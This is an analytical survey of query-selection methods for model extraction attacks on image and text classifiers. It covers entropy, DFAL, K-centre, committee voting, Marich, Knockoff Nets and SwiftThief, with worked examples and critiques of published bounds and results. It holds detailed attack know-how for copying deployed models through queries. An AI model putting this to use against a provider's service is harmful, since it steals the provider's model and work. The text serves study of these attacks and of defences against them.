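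With two classes, the three rules rank items in the same order, because the top probability determines the other one. With many classes, the rankings can differ much more than in the table. Suppose a substitute for the traffic-sign classifier gives one sign 70% and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining 42. The entropy is 1.73, whereas an exact tie between two signs has an entropy of 0.69. An attacker using entropy would therefore query the item with a clear winner before the tied one. For an attacker who wants the two models to predict the same class, margin seems the more natural choice, since it measures how close the substitute is to changing its prediction.

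All three scores assume that the substitute names whichever class has the highest probability. The tweet classifier that Shi and colleagues built in 2018 instead used a threshold tuned to balance errors on the two classes. The best value was 0.17 rather than 0.5, so their attacker queried tweets whose score was close to 0.17. Their filter was also much looser than ActiveThief's. From 500, 1,000 and 2,000 candidate tweets, they sent 224, 579 and 1,007 to the service, roughly half each time, while the ActiveThief example sends 700 of about 99,000 candidates in its first selected batch.

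### Distance to the decision boundary

A network's probabilities may be a poor guide to how close an input is to the decision boundary. Ducoffe and Precioso point to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an input alters the network's answer, yet the network is very confident in the new answer. Their rule, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL), estimates how much each input would have to change before the network changed its answer, and queries the inputs that need the smallest changes.

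The calculation comes from DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples. Suppose a two-class model computes a score $f(x)$ and chooses the class by its sign. If the model is linear, the shortest step to the boundary is

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. For the boundary $2x_1+x_2=8$ from the counterfactual example, take $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-8$. At the point $(1,1)$ the score is $-5$ and the gradient is $(2,1)$, whose squared length is 5. The step is therefore $(2,1)$, which leads to $(3,2)$, a distance of about 2.24.

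Dividing by the gradient separates distance from confidence. If the model converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, it assigns its answer at $(1,1)$ a probability of 99.3%. Dividing $f$ by ten leaves the boundary in place and the distance at 2.24, but lowers that probability to 62%. In a linear model the score is equally steep everywhere, so ranking inputs by distance or by confidence gives the same order. In a neural network the steepness varies from input to input, and the two orders can differ.

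Networks also have curved boundaries, so one step may not be enough. DeepFool takes the step, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats until the class changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review from 2019, explains how this works with several classes: *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes DeepFool as approximating the boundary with each other class by a flat one and moving to the nearest. If $\hat x$ is the point where the class finally changes, the score in ActiveThief is

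$$\alpha(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2,$$

and the attacker queries the $k$ items with the lowest values. Since $\hat x$ really is on the other side of the boundary, the true distance can be shorter than the estimate but not longer.

The attacker can calculate these gradients because they own the substitute. This takes more computation than reading off probabilities, since each item may need several steps. To save time, Ducoffe and Precioso score only a random subset of the pool in each round, while Oliynyk and colleagues split the pool into parts and select from one part per round. Text is harder because words cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can, and Pal and colleagues left DFAL out of their text experiments.

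In ActiveThief, the attacker uses the altered image only to measure the distance and sends the victim the original. Ducoffe and Precioso also add the altered image to the training set with the original's label, so each answer yields two training examples. They argue that this is safe because such a small change does not alter the true class. The argument is weaker for extraction, where the label that matters is the victim's, because the victim might classify the two images differently. Other attacks send the altered inputs themselves. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of CloudLeak, a 2020 attack that uses adversarial queries to explore the regions near the victim's boundaries.

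Measuring distance may not be worth the extra computation. Pal and colleagues compared DFAL with entropy on four image tasks at five budgets each. DFAL gave higher agreement in 12 of the 20 comparisons, including four of the five on traffic signs, but entropy did better in three of the five comparisons on each of clothing images and CIFAR-10.

### Committees and Army of Thieves

An attacker can also train several substitutes on the same labels and query the items on which they disagree, a method called query by committee. If the substitutes predict different classes for an item, at least one of them must be wrong about how the victim classifies it, and the victim's answer will show which. The method resembles the theoretical algorithms that rule out candidate models, but it uses only a handful of candidates.

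*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal et al., 2023) used five substitutes with different architectures: AlexNet, ResNet-34 (also the victim's architecture), DenseNet121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2. All five were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, with accuracies from 57% to 81%. The attacker had a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet images and a budget of 30,000 hard labels. It used 3,000 labels for validation and split the other 27,000 into ten batches of 2,700, choosing the first batch at random.

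They tried two ways of choosing the remaining batches. Consensus entropy averages the five probability lists and takes the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p(x)),\qquad \bar p(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}p^{(m)}(x),$$

where $p^{(m)}(x)$ is the list from substitute $m$. Label disagreement looks only at each substitute's top class. If $v_j(x)$ is the share of the five that choose class $j$, the score is

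$$H(v(x))=-\sum_j v_j(x)\log v_j(x).$$

It is zero when all five choose the same class and highest when they choose five different ones.

Consensus entropy selects items on which every substitute is uncertain as well as items on which the substitutes confidently disagree, while label disagreement selects only the disagreements. Suppose all five substitutes give an image the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. For another image, three substitutes give 0.95 to the first class and 0.03 to the second, while the other two give 0.03 to the first and 0.95 to the second. The consensus entropies are almost the same, 0.74 and 0.76, but the label disagreement is zero for the first image, because all five substitutes choose the same class, and 0.67 for the second.

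Label disagreement is also a coarse measure. Five votes can divide in only seven ways, so a pool of 1.2 million images has at most seven different scores. Large groups of images must tie, and the score cannot rank the images within each group.

| Victim's task | Agreement, consensus entropy | Agreement, label disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 82.97% | 83.82% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 49.90% | 47.95% |
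| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 64.92% | 66.10% |
| CUBS-200 (200 bird species) | 41.68% | 36.46% |

Neither rule is consistently better in Jindal and colleagues' results. The largest difference is on the bird species, where consensus entropy leads by about five points. None of the five substitutes agreed with the victim on more than 40% of the bird images, so perhaps they disagreed with one another on so many images that counting votes did little to distinguish one image from another.

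Jindal and colleagues credit the committee with selecting less noisy samples, but it also has drawbacks. An item that is informative for one substitute may not be for another, and they suggest this is why some substitutes became less accurate in later rounds. On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B2 alone reached 87.12% agreement, more than the majority vote of all five networks. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from including a stronger network. The attacker must also train five networks in every round, although the number of victim queries stays the same.

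### Seed size, batch size and number of rounds

The seed has to be random because an untrained network's scores provide no useful information about the pool. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) uses a random first batch for every rule that needs a trained model, so that all the rules it compares start from the same point. A large seed leaves fewer queries for selection, but a very small one may leave the substitute too poor to rank the pool. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect this is why active learning did not always help at budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

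Oliynyk and colleagues chose the seed size and number of rounds by testing different values on validation data. This is reasonable in a benchmark but awkward in an actual attack, because each setting selects different items and the attacker would have to query the victim for those labels too. Measuring agreement on their validation set also requires the victim's answers to all 5,000 images, five times their smallest query budget. ActiveThief counts validation labels in its budget, so the two papers' query counts are not directly comparable when budgets are small.

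Retraining a deep network after every answer would be slow, and Ducoffe and Precioso add that it takes several new examples to affect training consistently. Larger batches may work about as well as smaller ones. *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that entropy performed about equally well with batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000. *Model-Centric and Data-Centric Aspects of Active Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that batch size mattered when a network trained incrementally but not when it trained on all the labels collected so far, as ActiveThief's substitute does. It attributes the latter result to the older labels, which dilute the effect of a batch with only one or a few classes. Near-duplicates within a batch can still waste queries, so ActiveThief also includes rules for choosing varied items, such as K-centre.

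ActiveThief retrains the substitute from scratch in every round, using the same random starting weights each time. Continuing from the previous round's weights would be faster, but *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) retrains from scratch because the network might otherwise overfit the oldest examples, having trained on them for longest. *Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques* (2023) cites earlier experiments by Ash and Adams in which networks that had first trained on another dataset learned faster but did worse on new data than networks with random starting weights. According to *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (2022), most deep active-learning methods retrain from scratch, and the number of rounds depends on the available time and computation.

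For a fixed budget, more rounds mean smaller batches and more frequent updates to the scores. Pal and colleagues tested this with 10,000 queries, doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 and so halving each batch from 700 to 350. They reported the result for the best selection rule on each task:

| Victim's task | Agreement, 10 rounds | Agreement, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.80% | 96.74% |
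| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.51% | 78.84% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.20% | 64.23% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 72.71% | 72.78% |

The CIFAR-10 improvement amounts to three of the 10,000 test images and requires training the substitute 21 times instead of 11. Only the clothing task shows a substantial gain, and part of it may be chance. In the same paper's ten-round experiments on that task, agreement under one rule fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries, so results can evidently vary by a couple of points for reasons unrelated to the number of rounds.

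## How does the attack avoid asking the same thing many times?

The uncertainty rules score each pool item separately. In the ActiveThief example, the attacker chooses all 700 items of a batch using the same substitute's scores, without retraining it in between. Two almost identical pictures get almost identical scores, so an attacker who queries one will usually query the other too, even though the second label adds little to the first.

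Items can also be redundant without looking alike. Shukla (2020), in *Model Extraction and Active Learning*, points out that a rule favouring items near decision boundaries may choose items close to only a few of them. A victim with ten classes has up to 45 boundaries between pairs of classes. If the substitute mostly confuses cats with dogs, all 700 queries could be near that one boundary.

Retraining after every answer would remove much of this redundancy, because the label of one picture would change the score of a near-identical one. In the example, though, the attacker would have to train the substitute 7,000 times instead of ten. Most attacks instead compare the items in a batch with one another, or with items the victim has already labelled.

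### K-centre

K-centre selects items unlike those already labelled, without considering uncertainty. It comes from the geometric problem of placing a fixed number of centres so that no point is far from its nearest centre. Sener and Savarese applied the idea to training image classifiers in 2018, and Pal and colleagues use a greedy version of their method, which picks one centre at a time.

Let $p(x)$ be the substitute's list of class probabilities for item $x$, $L$ the set of labelled items and $U$ the rest of the pool. The next query is

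$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{c\in L}\ \lVert p(x)-p(c)\rVert_2^2.$$

For each item in $U$, the attacker finds the labelled item with the most similar probabilities. They then choose the item whose nearest match is farthest away. The chosen item becomes a centre too, and the attacker repeats this until the batch is full. The formula uses the substitute's prediction for each centre, not the victim's answer, so the attacker can choose a whole batch before sending any of it. Greedy selection may not find the best set of centres, but the largest distance from any item to its nearest centre is at most twice the smallest possible.

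Suppose the victim has just labelled item B from the earlier example, to which the substitute gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The attacker has not yet retrained the substitute, and the pool contains A, D and B′, which is nearly identical to B.

| Item | Substitute's probabilities | Margin | Squared distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B′ | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1302 |
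| D | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.4142 |

An attacker using margin would query B′ and probably learn the same thing they just learned from B. An attacker using K-centre would query D, which the substitute already classifies with 95% confidence. That query may be wasted too, if the victim gives the expected answer. But if the substitute is confidently wrong about D, the query will reveal a mistake that the uncertainty rules tend to miss.

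K-centre chooses items by the distances between the substitute's probability vectors. Two items that the substitute assigns with certainty to different classes have a squared distance of 2, the largest possible. K-centre therefore tends to start with confident predictions of classes that no centre represents yet. Once every class has such a centre, the most distant items are those whose probability is spread over many classes. An even split over $m$ classes has a squared distance of $1-1/m$ from the nearest of these centres, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. At this stage K-centre resembles entropy sampling, except that it avoids repeatedly choosing the same uncertain mixture of classes.

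When distance is measured between outputs, two unrelated photographs that the substitute labels "cat" with 99% confidence look like duplicates, even if the substitute would learn different things from them. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, use K-centre as a baseline but compare embeddings, the network's internal representations of inputs, which usually hold more detail than the final probabilities. They also explain that some other methods of choosing a representative subset do not suit extraction because, for example, they need the average loss over a whole dataset, and the attacker would have to query every item to calculate it.

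### DFAL followed by K-centre

Pal and colleagues first use DFAL to shortlist $\rho$ items near the boundary, then use K-centre to choose a varied batch of $k$ items from that shortlist. They combine the two because the items DFAL finds may be redundant, while K-centre on its own may choose uninformative items.

The small example works the same way if margin replaces DFAL as the first filter. A shortlist of two contains B′ and A but not D. B′ is very close to B, so K-centre chooses A, an uncertain item that differs from what the victim has already labelled.

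The length of the shortlist sets the balance between the two rules. The attacker is using DFAL alone if $\rho=k$, because K-centre then selects every shortlisted item, and K-centre alone if the shortlist includes the whole pool. Pal and colleagues set $\rho$ equal to the total query budget, so with 10,000 queries the attacker shortlists 10,000 items and sends 700 of them in each round. With a budget of 30,000, the shortlist covers almost a third of the pool of 100,000 images, so DFAL excludes much less.

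Shukla, one of Pal's co-authors, compared the rules on four image tasks at five budgets each. The combination gave the highest agreement in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It beat DFAL in 15 and K-centre in 13. On the clothing images, its agreement averaged about 2.1 percentage points higher than K-centre's, but across the other three tasks the average difference was almost zero. The results also varied irregularly with budget. The combination was best on all four tasks at 20,000 and 30,000 queries, but on only one at 25,000. Shukla leaves open why one of the simpler rules sometimes wins.

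On this evidence, adding K-centre to DFAL is worthwhile, but the case for adding DFAL to K-centre rests largely on one dataset.

### Marich's objective

Pal and colleagues combined two existing selection rules because the rules' weaknesses seemed complementary. Karmakar and Basu instead tried to derive a rule from a definition of successful extraction. Their attacker receives only hard labels and chooses queries from a public pool.

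The attack has two goals. In distributionally equivalent extraction, the substitute should give the same distribution of answers as the victim on the same inputs. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two distributions, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In max-information extraction, the substitute's answers should give as much information as possible about the victim's. Mutual information measures this, and is zero when the two sets of answers are independent.

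Let $f$ be the victim, $\tilde f$ the substitute and $Q$ a query. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the substitute gives to the victim's answer. $H$ is the entropy of the substitute's prediction. Karmakar and Basu state an upper bound on the divergence for the best substitute,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\min_{\tilde f}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(Q),\tilde f(Q))]-H(\tilde f(Q)),$$

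and a lower bound on the mutual information,

$$I\ge\max_{\tilde f}\ -\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(Q),\tilde f(Q))]+H(\tilde f(Q)).$$

The expressions being optimised differ only in sign. An attacker can therefore pursue both goals by maximising one quantity,

$$F=-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(Q),\tilde f(Q))]+H(\tilde f(Q)).$$

The first term rewards a substitute that predicts the victim's answers well, and the second, the entropy term, rewards queries about which the substitute is uncertain. Ordinary training can improve the substitute for a fixed set of queries, but the attacker must still choose those queries. The entropy term seems to give uncertainty sampling a theoretical basis for this choice that it otherwise lacks.

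The bounds rest on an assumption that is not true in general. The KL divergence equals the expected loss minus the victim's entropy. Karmakar and Basu replace the victim's entropy with the substitute's, arguing that the substitute's cannot be higher because the substitute learns from the victim's outputs. For a counterexample, suppose the victim is certain of one class, and the substitute gives that class 70% and a second class 30%. The loss and the divergence are both 0.36, and the substitute's entropy is 0.61. The upper bound on the divergence would then be $0.36-0.61=-0.25$, which is impossible because a KL divergence is never negative. The argument fails whenever the substitute is less certain than the victim, and uncertainty sampling is likely to select items where this happens.

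The second bound has a different problem, which is that its proof swaps the two models in the loss. If one also calculates the entropy item by item, as the algorithm does, the bound equals minus a KL divergence and can never exceed zero. Mutual information is never negative, so the bound is true but guarantees nothing. The objective may still help in choosing queries, but these proofs do not show that maximising it achieves either goal.

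### Marich's three filters

Marich starts with a random seed and then selects queries in rounds. In each round, the attacker passes the pool through three filters:

1. **Entropy.** Keep the $m$ pool items with the highest entropy under the current substitute.
2. **Entropy gradients.** For each of these items, calculate how the entropy would change if the input changed slightly. Group the resulting gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keep the $\gamma_1m$ items closest to the cluster centres.
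3. **Closeness to past errors.** Among the items labelled in earlier rounds, find those with the highest loss, again as many as there are classes. Keep the $\gamma_1\gamma_2m$ remaining candidates closest to them.

The attacker sends the survivors to the victim and continues training the substitute from its current weights, whereas ActiveThief restarts from scratch.

The second filter is meant to make the queries more varied. Two items can have equally high entropy for different reasons, and their gradients may reveal this. For instance, one might become a clear "3" if a stroke were darker, and another a clear "7" if a line were longer.

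The third filter uses old errors because the attacker cannot calculate the loss on a new item until the victim has answered. It makes the seemingly reasonable assumption that the substitute is likely to be wrong near items it got wrong before. But the substitute has already trained on those items and still fits them badly. It may need more examples from that region, or the victim may label such items more or less arbitrarily, as could happen when a digit classifier has to label handwritten letters. In the second case, more queries would probably not help much.

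Karmakar and Basu set both $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ to 0.8 in every experiment. Out of 100 high-entropy candidates, 80 pass the second filter and 64 of those pass the third. With the same substitute model, plain entropy sampling would send the 64 candidates with the highest entropy, so the two methods must share at least 28 queries. The filters discard only 36 of the 100 candidates, which limits how much redundancy they can remove. If 50 of the candidates were copies of one picture, the attacker would still send at least 14 of them. DFAL with K-centre is much stricter, keeping only 7% of its shortlist in each round.

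Computing time determines the order of the filters. The entropy filter took 1.8 seconds to select 100 items out of 4,500, the gradient filter 10.6 and the error filter 41.6, so it makes sense to run the entropy filter on the whole pool and the others on what is left. Karmakar and Basu compare the filters only by running time and do not test Marich with a filter removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

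### Do the filters optimise the objective?

The filters at best approximate maximising $F$. No step in the algorithm calculates $F$ for a candidate batch or weighs its two terms against each other, and the third filter contradicts the formula as written. The loss has a minus sign in $F$, so an attacker who maximised $F$ would prefer queries on which the two models already agree. Karmakar and Basu nevertheless describe this term as pushing the attacker towards queries on which the models disagree most, which are the queries the third filter selects. A sensible argument for the filter is that training on today's largest errors should reduce the loss later, but this does not follow from the two bounds.

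Even if the filters followed the formula exactly, the attacker would still have to choose each query before seeing the victim's answer, and so could only estimate its effect on $F$. The natural estimate uses the substitute's probabilities. For item A, the entropy is 1.09. If the victim returns the first class, the loss is 0.92 and the item contributes 0.17 to $F$. If it returns either of the others, the loss is 1.20 and the contribution is −0.12. The substitute assigns a probability of 40% to the first outcome and 60% to the second, so the expected contribution is zero.

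The same calculation gives zero for every item, because the expected loss under the substitute's own probabilities equals the entropy. The attacker therefore cannot use $F$ to choose between queries. If the attacker gives the entropy term more weight, or reverses the sign of the loss to favour disagreement, the expected contribution becomes proportional to entropy, and the method becomes plain entropy sampling, as in the first filter.

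The second filter's formula, as printed, may not select varied queries. It minimises the total squared distance from each candidate's gradient to all the cluster centres, so it favours candidates between the clusters, which need not be varied. For example, if two centres lie at −1 and 1 on a line, a candidate at 0 has a total of 2, whereas a candidate on either centre has a total of 4. Variety would require candidates close to each centre in turn. The third filter's formula has the same form and favours candidates near the average of the past errors. An implementation that handled each centre separately would fit the description in the text better.

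So Marich is closer to entropy sampling with two extra filters than to a solution of the stated problem. It may still work well, and in Karmakar and Basu's own experiments it usually beat the simpler rules.

### Learning which categories to query

The adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets handles redundancy differently. Orekondy and colleagues assume that the attacker's pool has category labels, as ImageNet does. The attacker learns which categories are worth querying and draws a random image from the chosen category. To learn this, the attacker uses a gradient bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that shifts probability towards choices with above-average rewards.

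Each category $z$ has a weight $w_z$, and the attacker chooses it with probability

$$\pi(z)=\frac{e^{w_z}}{\sum_{z'}e^{w_{z'}}}.$$

After querying an image from category $z_t$ and calculating a reward $r$, the attacker updates every weight:

$$w_z\leftarrow w_z+\alpha\,(r-\bar r)\left(\mathbb{1}[z=z_t]-\pi(z)\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average recent reward and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. Suppose there are four categories, each with a probability of 25%, and a query earns 0.4 more than average. With $\alpha=1$, the chosen category's weight rises by 0.3 and the other three fall by 0.1 each. The attacker will now choose that category about 33% of the time.

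The reward can combine three measures:

- **Certainty** is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. A confident answer suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data.
- **Diversity** is high when the victim gives a class more probability than it has received on average in recent answers. This discourages the attacker from collecting the same answer again and again.
- **Loss** is high when the substitute's prediction differs from the victim's answer.

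The certainty reward is compatible with uncertainty sampling because it measures the victim's certainty, not the substitute's. An attacker can want images that the victim recognises and the substitute does not. With a pool of unrelated photographs, this could help the attacker avoid images that confuse both models because they have nothing to do with the victim's task. The policy uses the victim's answers for some images in a category to estimate how certain it would be about the rest. The reward requires soft labels, since with hard labels every answer would look equally certain.

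The policy also needs a labelled pool, which Pal and colleagues consider a serious limitation because good annotations may be hard to get. Orekondy and colleagues arrange the categories in a hierarchy from broad to specific, though the hierarchy may not be essential. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found no official code for the adaptive policy, so it reimplemented the policy with a single level of categories and obtained performance similar to the original results. This simpler version still requires a category label for each image.

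Later researchers have often left the policy out. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), which proposes a defence, tests it against Knockoff Nets without adaptive querying, partly because adaptive queries can form unusual patterns over time that a provider might detect. The paper also describes this non-adaptive version as state of the art, which suggests that the policy was not essential to a strong attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the policy, with only the loss as a reward.

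### Rare classes and likely training data

A batch of very different images can still get mostly the same few answers from the victim. Lee, Han and Lee (2024) found this in *SwiftThief* when they used ActiveThief to copy a digit classifier with ImageNet photographs. The victim assigned far more photographs to some digits than to others, and the substitute made more errors on the digits it rarely assigned.

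SwiftThief adds a rule for finding more examples of a rare class. It assumes that items the victim puts in the same class lie close together in the substitute's feature space, the internal representation just before classification. To make this more likely, the attacker trains the substitute partly by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. Let $g(x)$ be the features of item $x$ and $L_r$ the labelled items from the rarest class. The score is

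$$s(x)=\sum_{c\in L_r}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(c)\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. The attacker queries the items with the highest scores.

Unlike K-centre, which avoids items similar to those already labelled, SwiftThief seeks similar items if they resemble a class with few labels. To avoid collecting too many from one class, the attacker fills each batch in five steps and recalculates the rarest class after each. With a budget of 30,000 queries and ten rounds, each step adds 600 items. If the victim has never assigned a queried item to some class, $L_r$ is empty and the attacker has no example to search around.

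Items chosen in this way may lie far from the decision boundary, so SwiftThief uses the rule only late in the attack. It begins with a random batch, continues with entropy sampling, and switches when

$$B-|Q|\le N_R(\mu-\mu_R).$$

The left side is the number of queries left, where $B$ is the total budget and $|Q|$ is the number already sent. The right side is the number of labels needed to bring the rare classes, those with fewer labels than average, up to the average. $N_R$ is the number of rare classes, $\mu$ is the average number of labels per class, and $\mu_R$ is the average among the rare classes. Suppose the attacker has sent 24,000 of 30,000 queries to a victim with ten classes, and four rare classes have 900 labels each on average. The overall average is 2,400, so the rare classes need $4\times1{,}500=6{,}000$ more labels. This equals the number of queries left, so the attacker switches.

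The selection rule accounts for only a small part of SwiftThief's improvement. Changes to the training method raised the substitute's average accuracy across five tasks from 72.22% to 86.76%, and adding the selection rule raised it to 88.09%.

Lee and colleagues also describe MExMI, a 2022 attack that prefers pool items similar to the victim's training data. It finds them with membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular item. This adds relevance to the victim's task as a criterion, which neither uncertainty nor variety captures. But the original experiments assumed that the attacker had some of the victim's training data. When Lee and colleagues ran MExMI without any, its substitutes were less accurate than ActiveThief's on three of five tasks. MExMI also uses semi-supervised learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its selection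 rule.

In Liu's method, the attacker first selects the pool items that a pre-trained model classifies with high confidence, then uses contrastive learning to choose a set that covers their different features. DFAL with K-centre also filters the pool before looking for variety, but it first keeps the items closest to the boundary. If the pre-trained model gave the same probabilities as the substitute in the small example, Liu's filter would favour D, which a margin shortlist leaves out.

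## How many labels does selection save in experiments?

For a simple linear victim, theory suggests that an attacker who chooses queries well might need only a hundredth of the labels that random sampling needs. Experiments on image and text classifiers have mostly found much smaller savings, typically between a tenth and a third of the queries when selection helps. A few experiments show far larger gains, which may have other causes, and in several others random sampling did as well or better. The measurements only sometimes support the usual view, expressed by Zhao and colleagues, that attackers reduce the total number of queries by using earlier answers to design later ones.

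### From an agreement gap to a label saving

Most papers report agreement or accuracy at a fixed query budget. To work out how many labels selection saves, we can look up how many random queries it takes to match the agreement a selection rule reaches with a given budget.

Pal and colleagues published the most useful table for estimating these savings in 2020. They attacked three image and three text classifiers at five query budgets each, using hard labels. On traffic signs, K-centre reached 83.59% agreement with 20,000 queries. Random sampling reached 82.14% with 25,000 and 83.84% with 30,000. By linear interpolation, random sampling would need about 29,300 queries to reach 83.59%, so K-centre saved about 9,300, or 32%.

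The same calculation for all six victims, with K-centre at 20,000 queries, gives:

| Victim's task | K-centre | Random | Gap (points) | Random queries needed to match K-centre | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.47% | 95.90% | 0.57 | 21,800 | 8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72.97% | 71.38% | 1.59 | 22,000 | 9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 83.59% | 79.49% | 4.10 | 29,300 | 32% |
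| Film reviews (MR) | 81.96% | 79.46% | 2.50 | 28,100 | 29% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 80.24% | 74.70% | 5.54 | 24,600 | 19% |
| News topics (AG News) | 84.21% | 82.76% | 1.45 | 30,000 | 33% |

The gap in agreement is a poor guide to the number of queries saved. IMDB has the largest gap, but AG News, with a gap about a quarter of the size, has the largest saving. The saving also depends on how fast random sampling is improving. If its agreement rises by $s$ points per thousand queries, a gap of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a saving of about $\Delta/s$ thousand queries. On AG News, random sampling gained only 1.44 points between 20,000 and 30,000 queries, so a lead of 1.45 points corresponds to a saving of 10,000 queries. On IMDB, it gained 6.01 points between 20,000 and 25,000 queries, so a lead of 5.54 points saves only about 4,600.

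These estimates are probably a little high. Learning curves usually flatten as the budget grows, so the true curve lies above a straight line drawn between two measured points, and random sampling catches up at a smaller budget than the line would give.

Savings also vary with the budget. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, K-centre reached 64.20% and random sampling reached 63.75%. That is a difference of 45 test images out of 10,000 and a saving of about 400 queries. With the same budget on handwritten digits, K-centre matched about 19,300 random queries, a saving of almost half.

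Across all 30 combinations of task and budget, K-centre's agreement averaged 2.0 points higher than random sampling's. Entropy's averaged 1.1 points higher, with most of that lead coming from the text tasks, where it averaged 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 on images. Pal and colleagues tested DFAL followed by K-centre only on images, where it led random sampling by 1.8 points, the same as K-centre alone.

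The paper's headline range of 61.52% to 98.18% agreement shows none of this, because random sampling reached 63.75% to 97.48% in the same experiments. A small part of the pool is enough to train a fairly good copy, but an attacker could choose that part at random and do nearly as well.

Selection also did little to help an attacker who wants to use the copy to fool the victim. Pal and colleagues built adversarial examples on several substitutes and counted how many the victim misclassified. On handwritten digits, DFAL raised the share from 49.77% to 59.55%. On CIFAR-10, random sampling gave the highest share, 85.76%. On traffic signs, random sampling and the three rules they tested were within half a percentage point of one another.

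### How much of the gap is noise?

On IMDB, random sampling's agreement fell from 78.79% to 74.70% as the budget grew from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, then rose to 80.71% at 25,000. Adding 5,000 labels from the same pool should not make a copy four points worse, so the dip probably comes from bad luck in the draw of texts or the training run. If random sampling's score at 20,000 queries had been halfway between its scores at 15,000 and 25,000, K-centre's lead there would have been 0.49 points instead of 5.54.

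The dip also makes some savings ambiguous. K-centre reached 77.67% on IMDB with 10,000 queries. Random sampling passed that level at about 14,200 queries, fell below it, and passed it again at about 22,500. K-centre saved either 30% or 56% of the queries, depending on which crossing we use.

Pal and colleagues give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so we cannot tell how many of the other gaps are partly due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single gap, because K-centre beat random sampling in 28 of the 30 comparisons. If the selection rule made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 28 or more wins would happen less than once in a million times. The comparisons are not independent, since those on the same task share a victim and a test set, but it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to luck. Entropy won 23 of 30, which is weaker evidence,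 and only nine of the 15 on images.

The selection rules used more computation than random sampling. With a selection rule and ten rounds, the attacker trains the substitute 11 times, whereas Pal and colleagues did not run random sampling in rounds. The extra training gives the selection rules no direct advantage, because the final substitute is trained from scratch either way. But an attacker using random sampling could use the spare computing time to train several substitutes and combine their predictions by vote, and the table doesn't include that baseline.

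### The largest reported gains

Marich (2023) has the largest lead over random sampling in these comparisons. Karmakar and Basu compared it with random sampling and four other rules, giving each the same number of queries. The figures below are mean accuracies on the victim's task, with standard deviations. "Best other rule" means the most accurate of K-centre, entropy, margin and least confidence.

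| Victim → substitute | Pool | Queries | Marich | Random | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression → same (digits) | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 73.98 ± 5.96% | 46.91 ± 5.69% | Margin, 52.60 ± 3.55% |
| Logistic regression → same (digits) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 81.06 ± 0.56% | 69.18 ± 3.72% | Entropy, 79.09 ± 1.82% |
| Convolutional network → same (digits) | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.83 ± 1.62% | 82.52 ± 4.87% | Least confidence, 85.53 ± 2.45% |
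| ResNet → convolutional network (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | 8,429 | 56.11 ± 1.34% | 40.66 ± 2.58% | Least confidence, 42.05 ± 1.38% |
| ResNet → pretrained ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | 8,429 | 71.65 ± 0.88% | 70.49 ± 2.02% | K-centre, 70.67 ± 0.12% |

The paper's main table compares Marich with a single "best of competitors", which is not always the most accurate competing method. For the convolutional network copying digits and the one copying the ResNet, that column gives the accuracy of random sampling, although least confidence was more accurate in both cases. The paper also reports some query budgets inconsistently. An appendix gives 1,863 queries for the convolutional network on digits, but the main table gives 6,317. The main table is probably right, because the listed batch sizes imply about 6,300.

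The last two rows have the same victim, pool and budget, and differ only in the substitute. Marich leads random sampling by 15.5 points with a convolutional network but by only 1.2 points with a pretrained ResNet-18, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of random sampling's results. Changing the substitute improved random sampling by about 30 points, far more than any selection rule did. An attacker who can download a pretrained network would therefore gain little from Marich in this experiment.

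Karmakar and Basu also attacked a BERT-based news classifier. With 1,070 queries from AG News, Marich reached 87.01% accuracy, compared with 76.41% for the listed rival. In another experiment with 474 queries, Marich averaged 85.45% and random sampling averaged 76.31%, but random sampling had a standard deviation of 16.78 points. With so few labels, the quality of the copy could vary greatly from one random draw to another.

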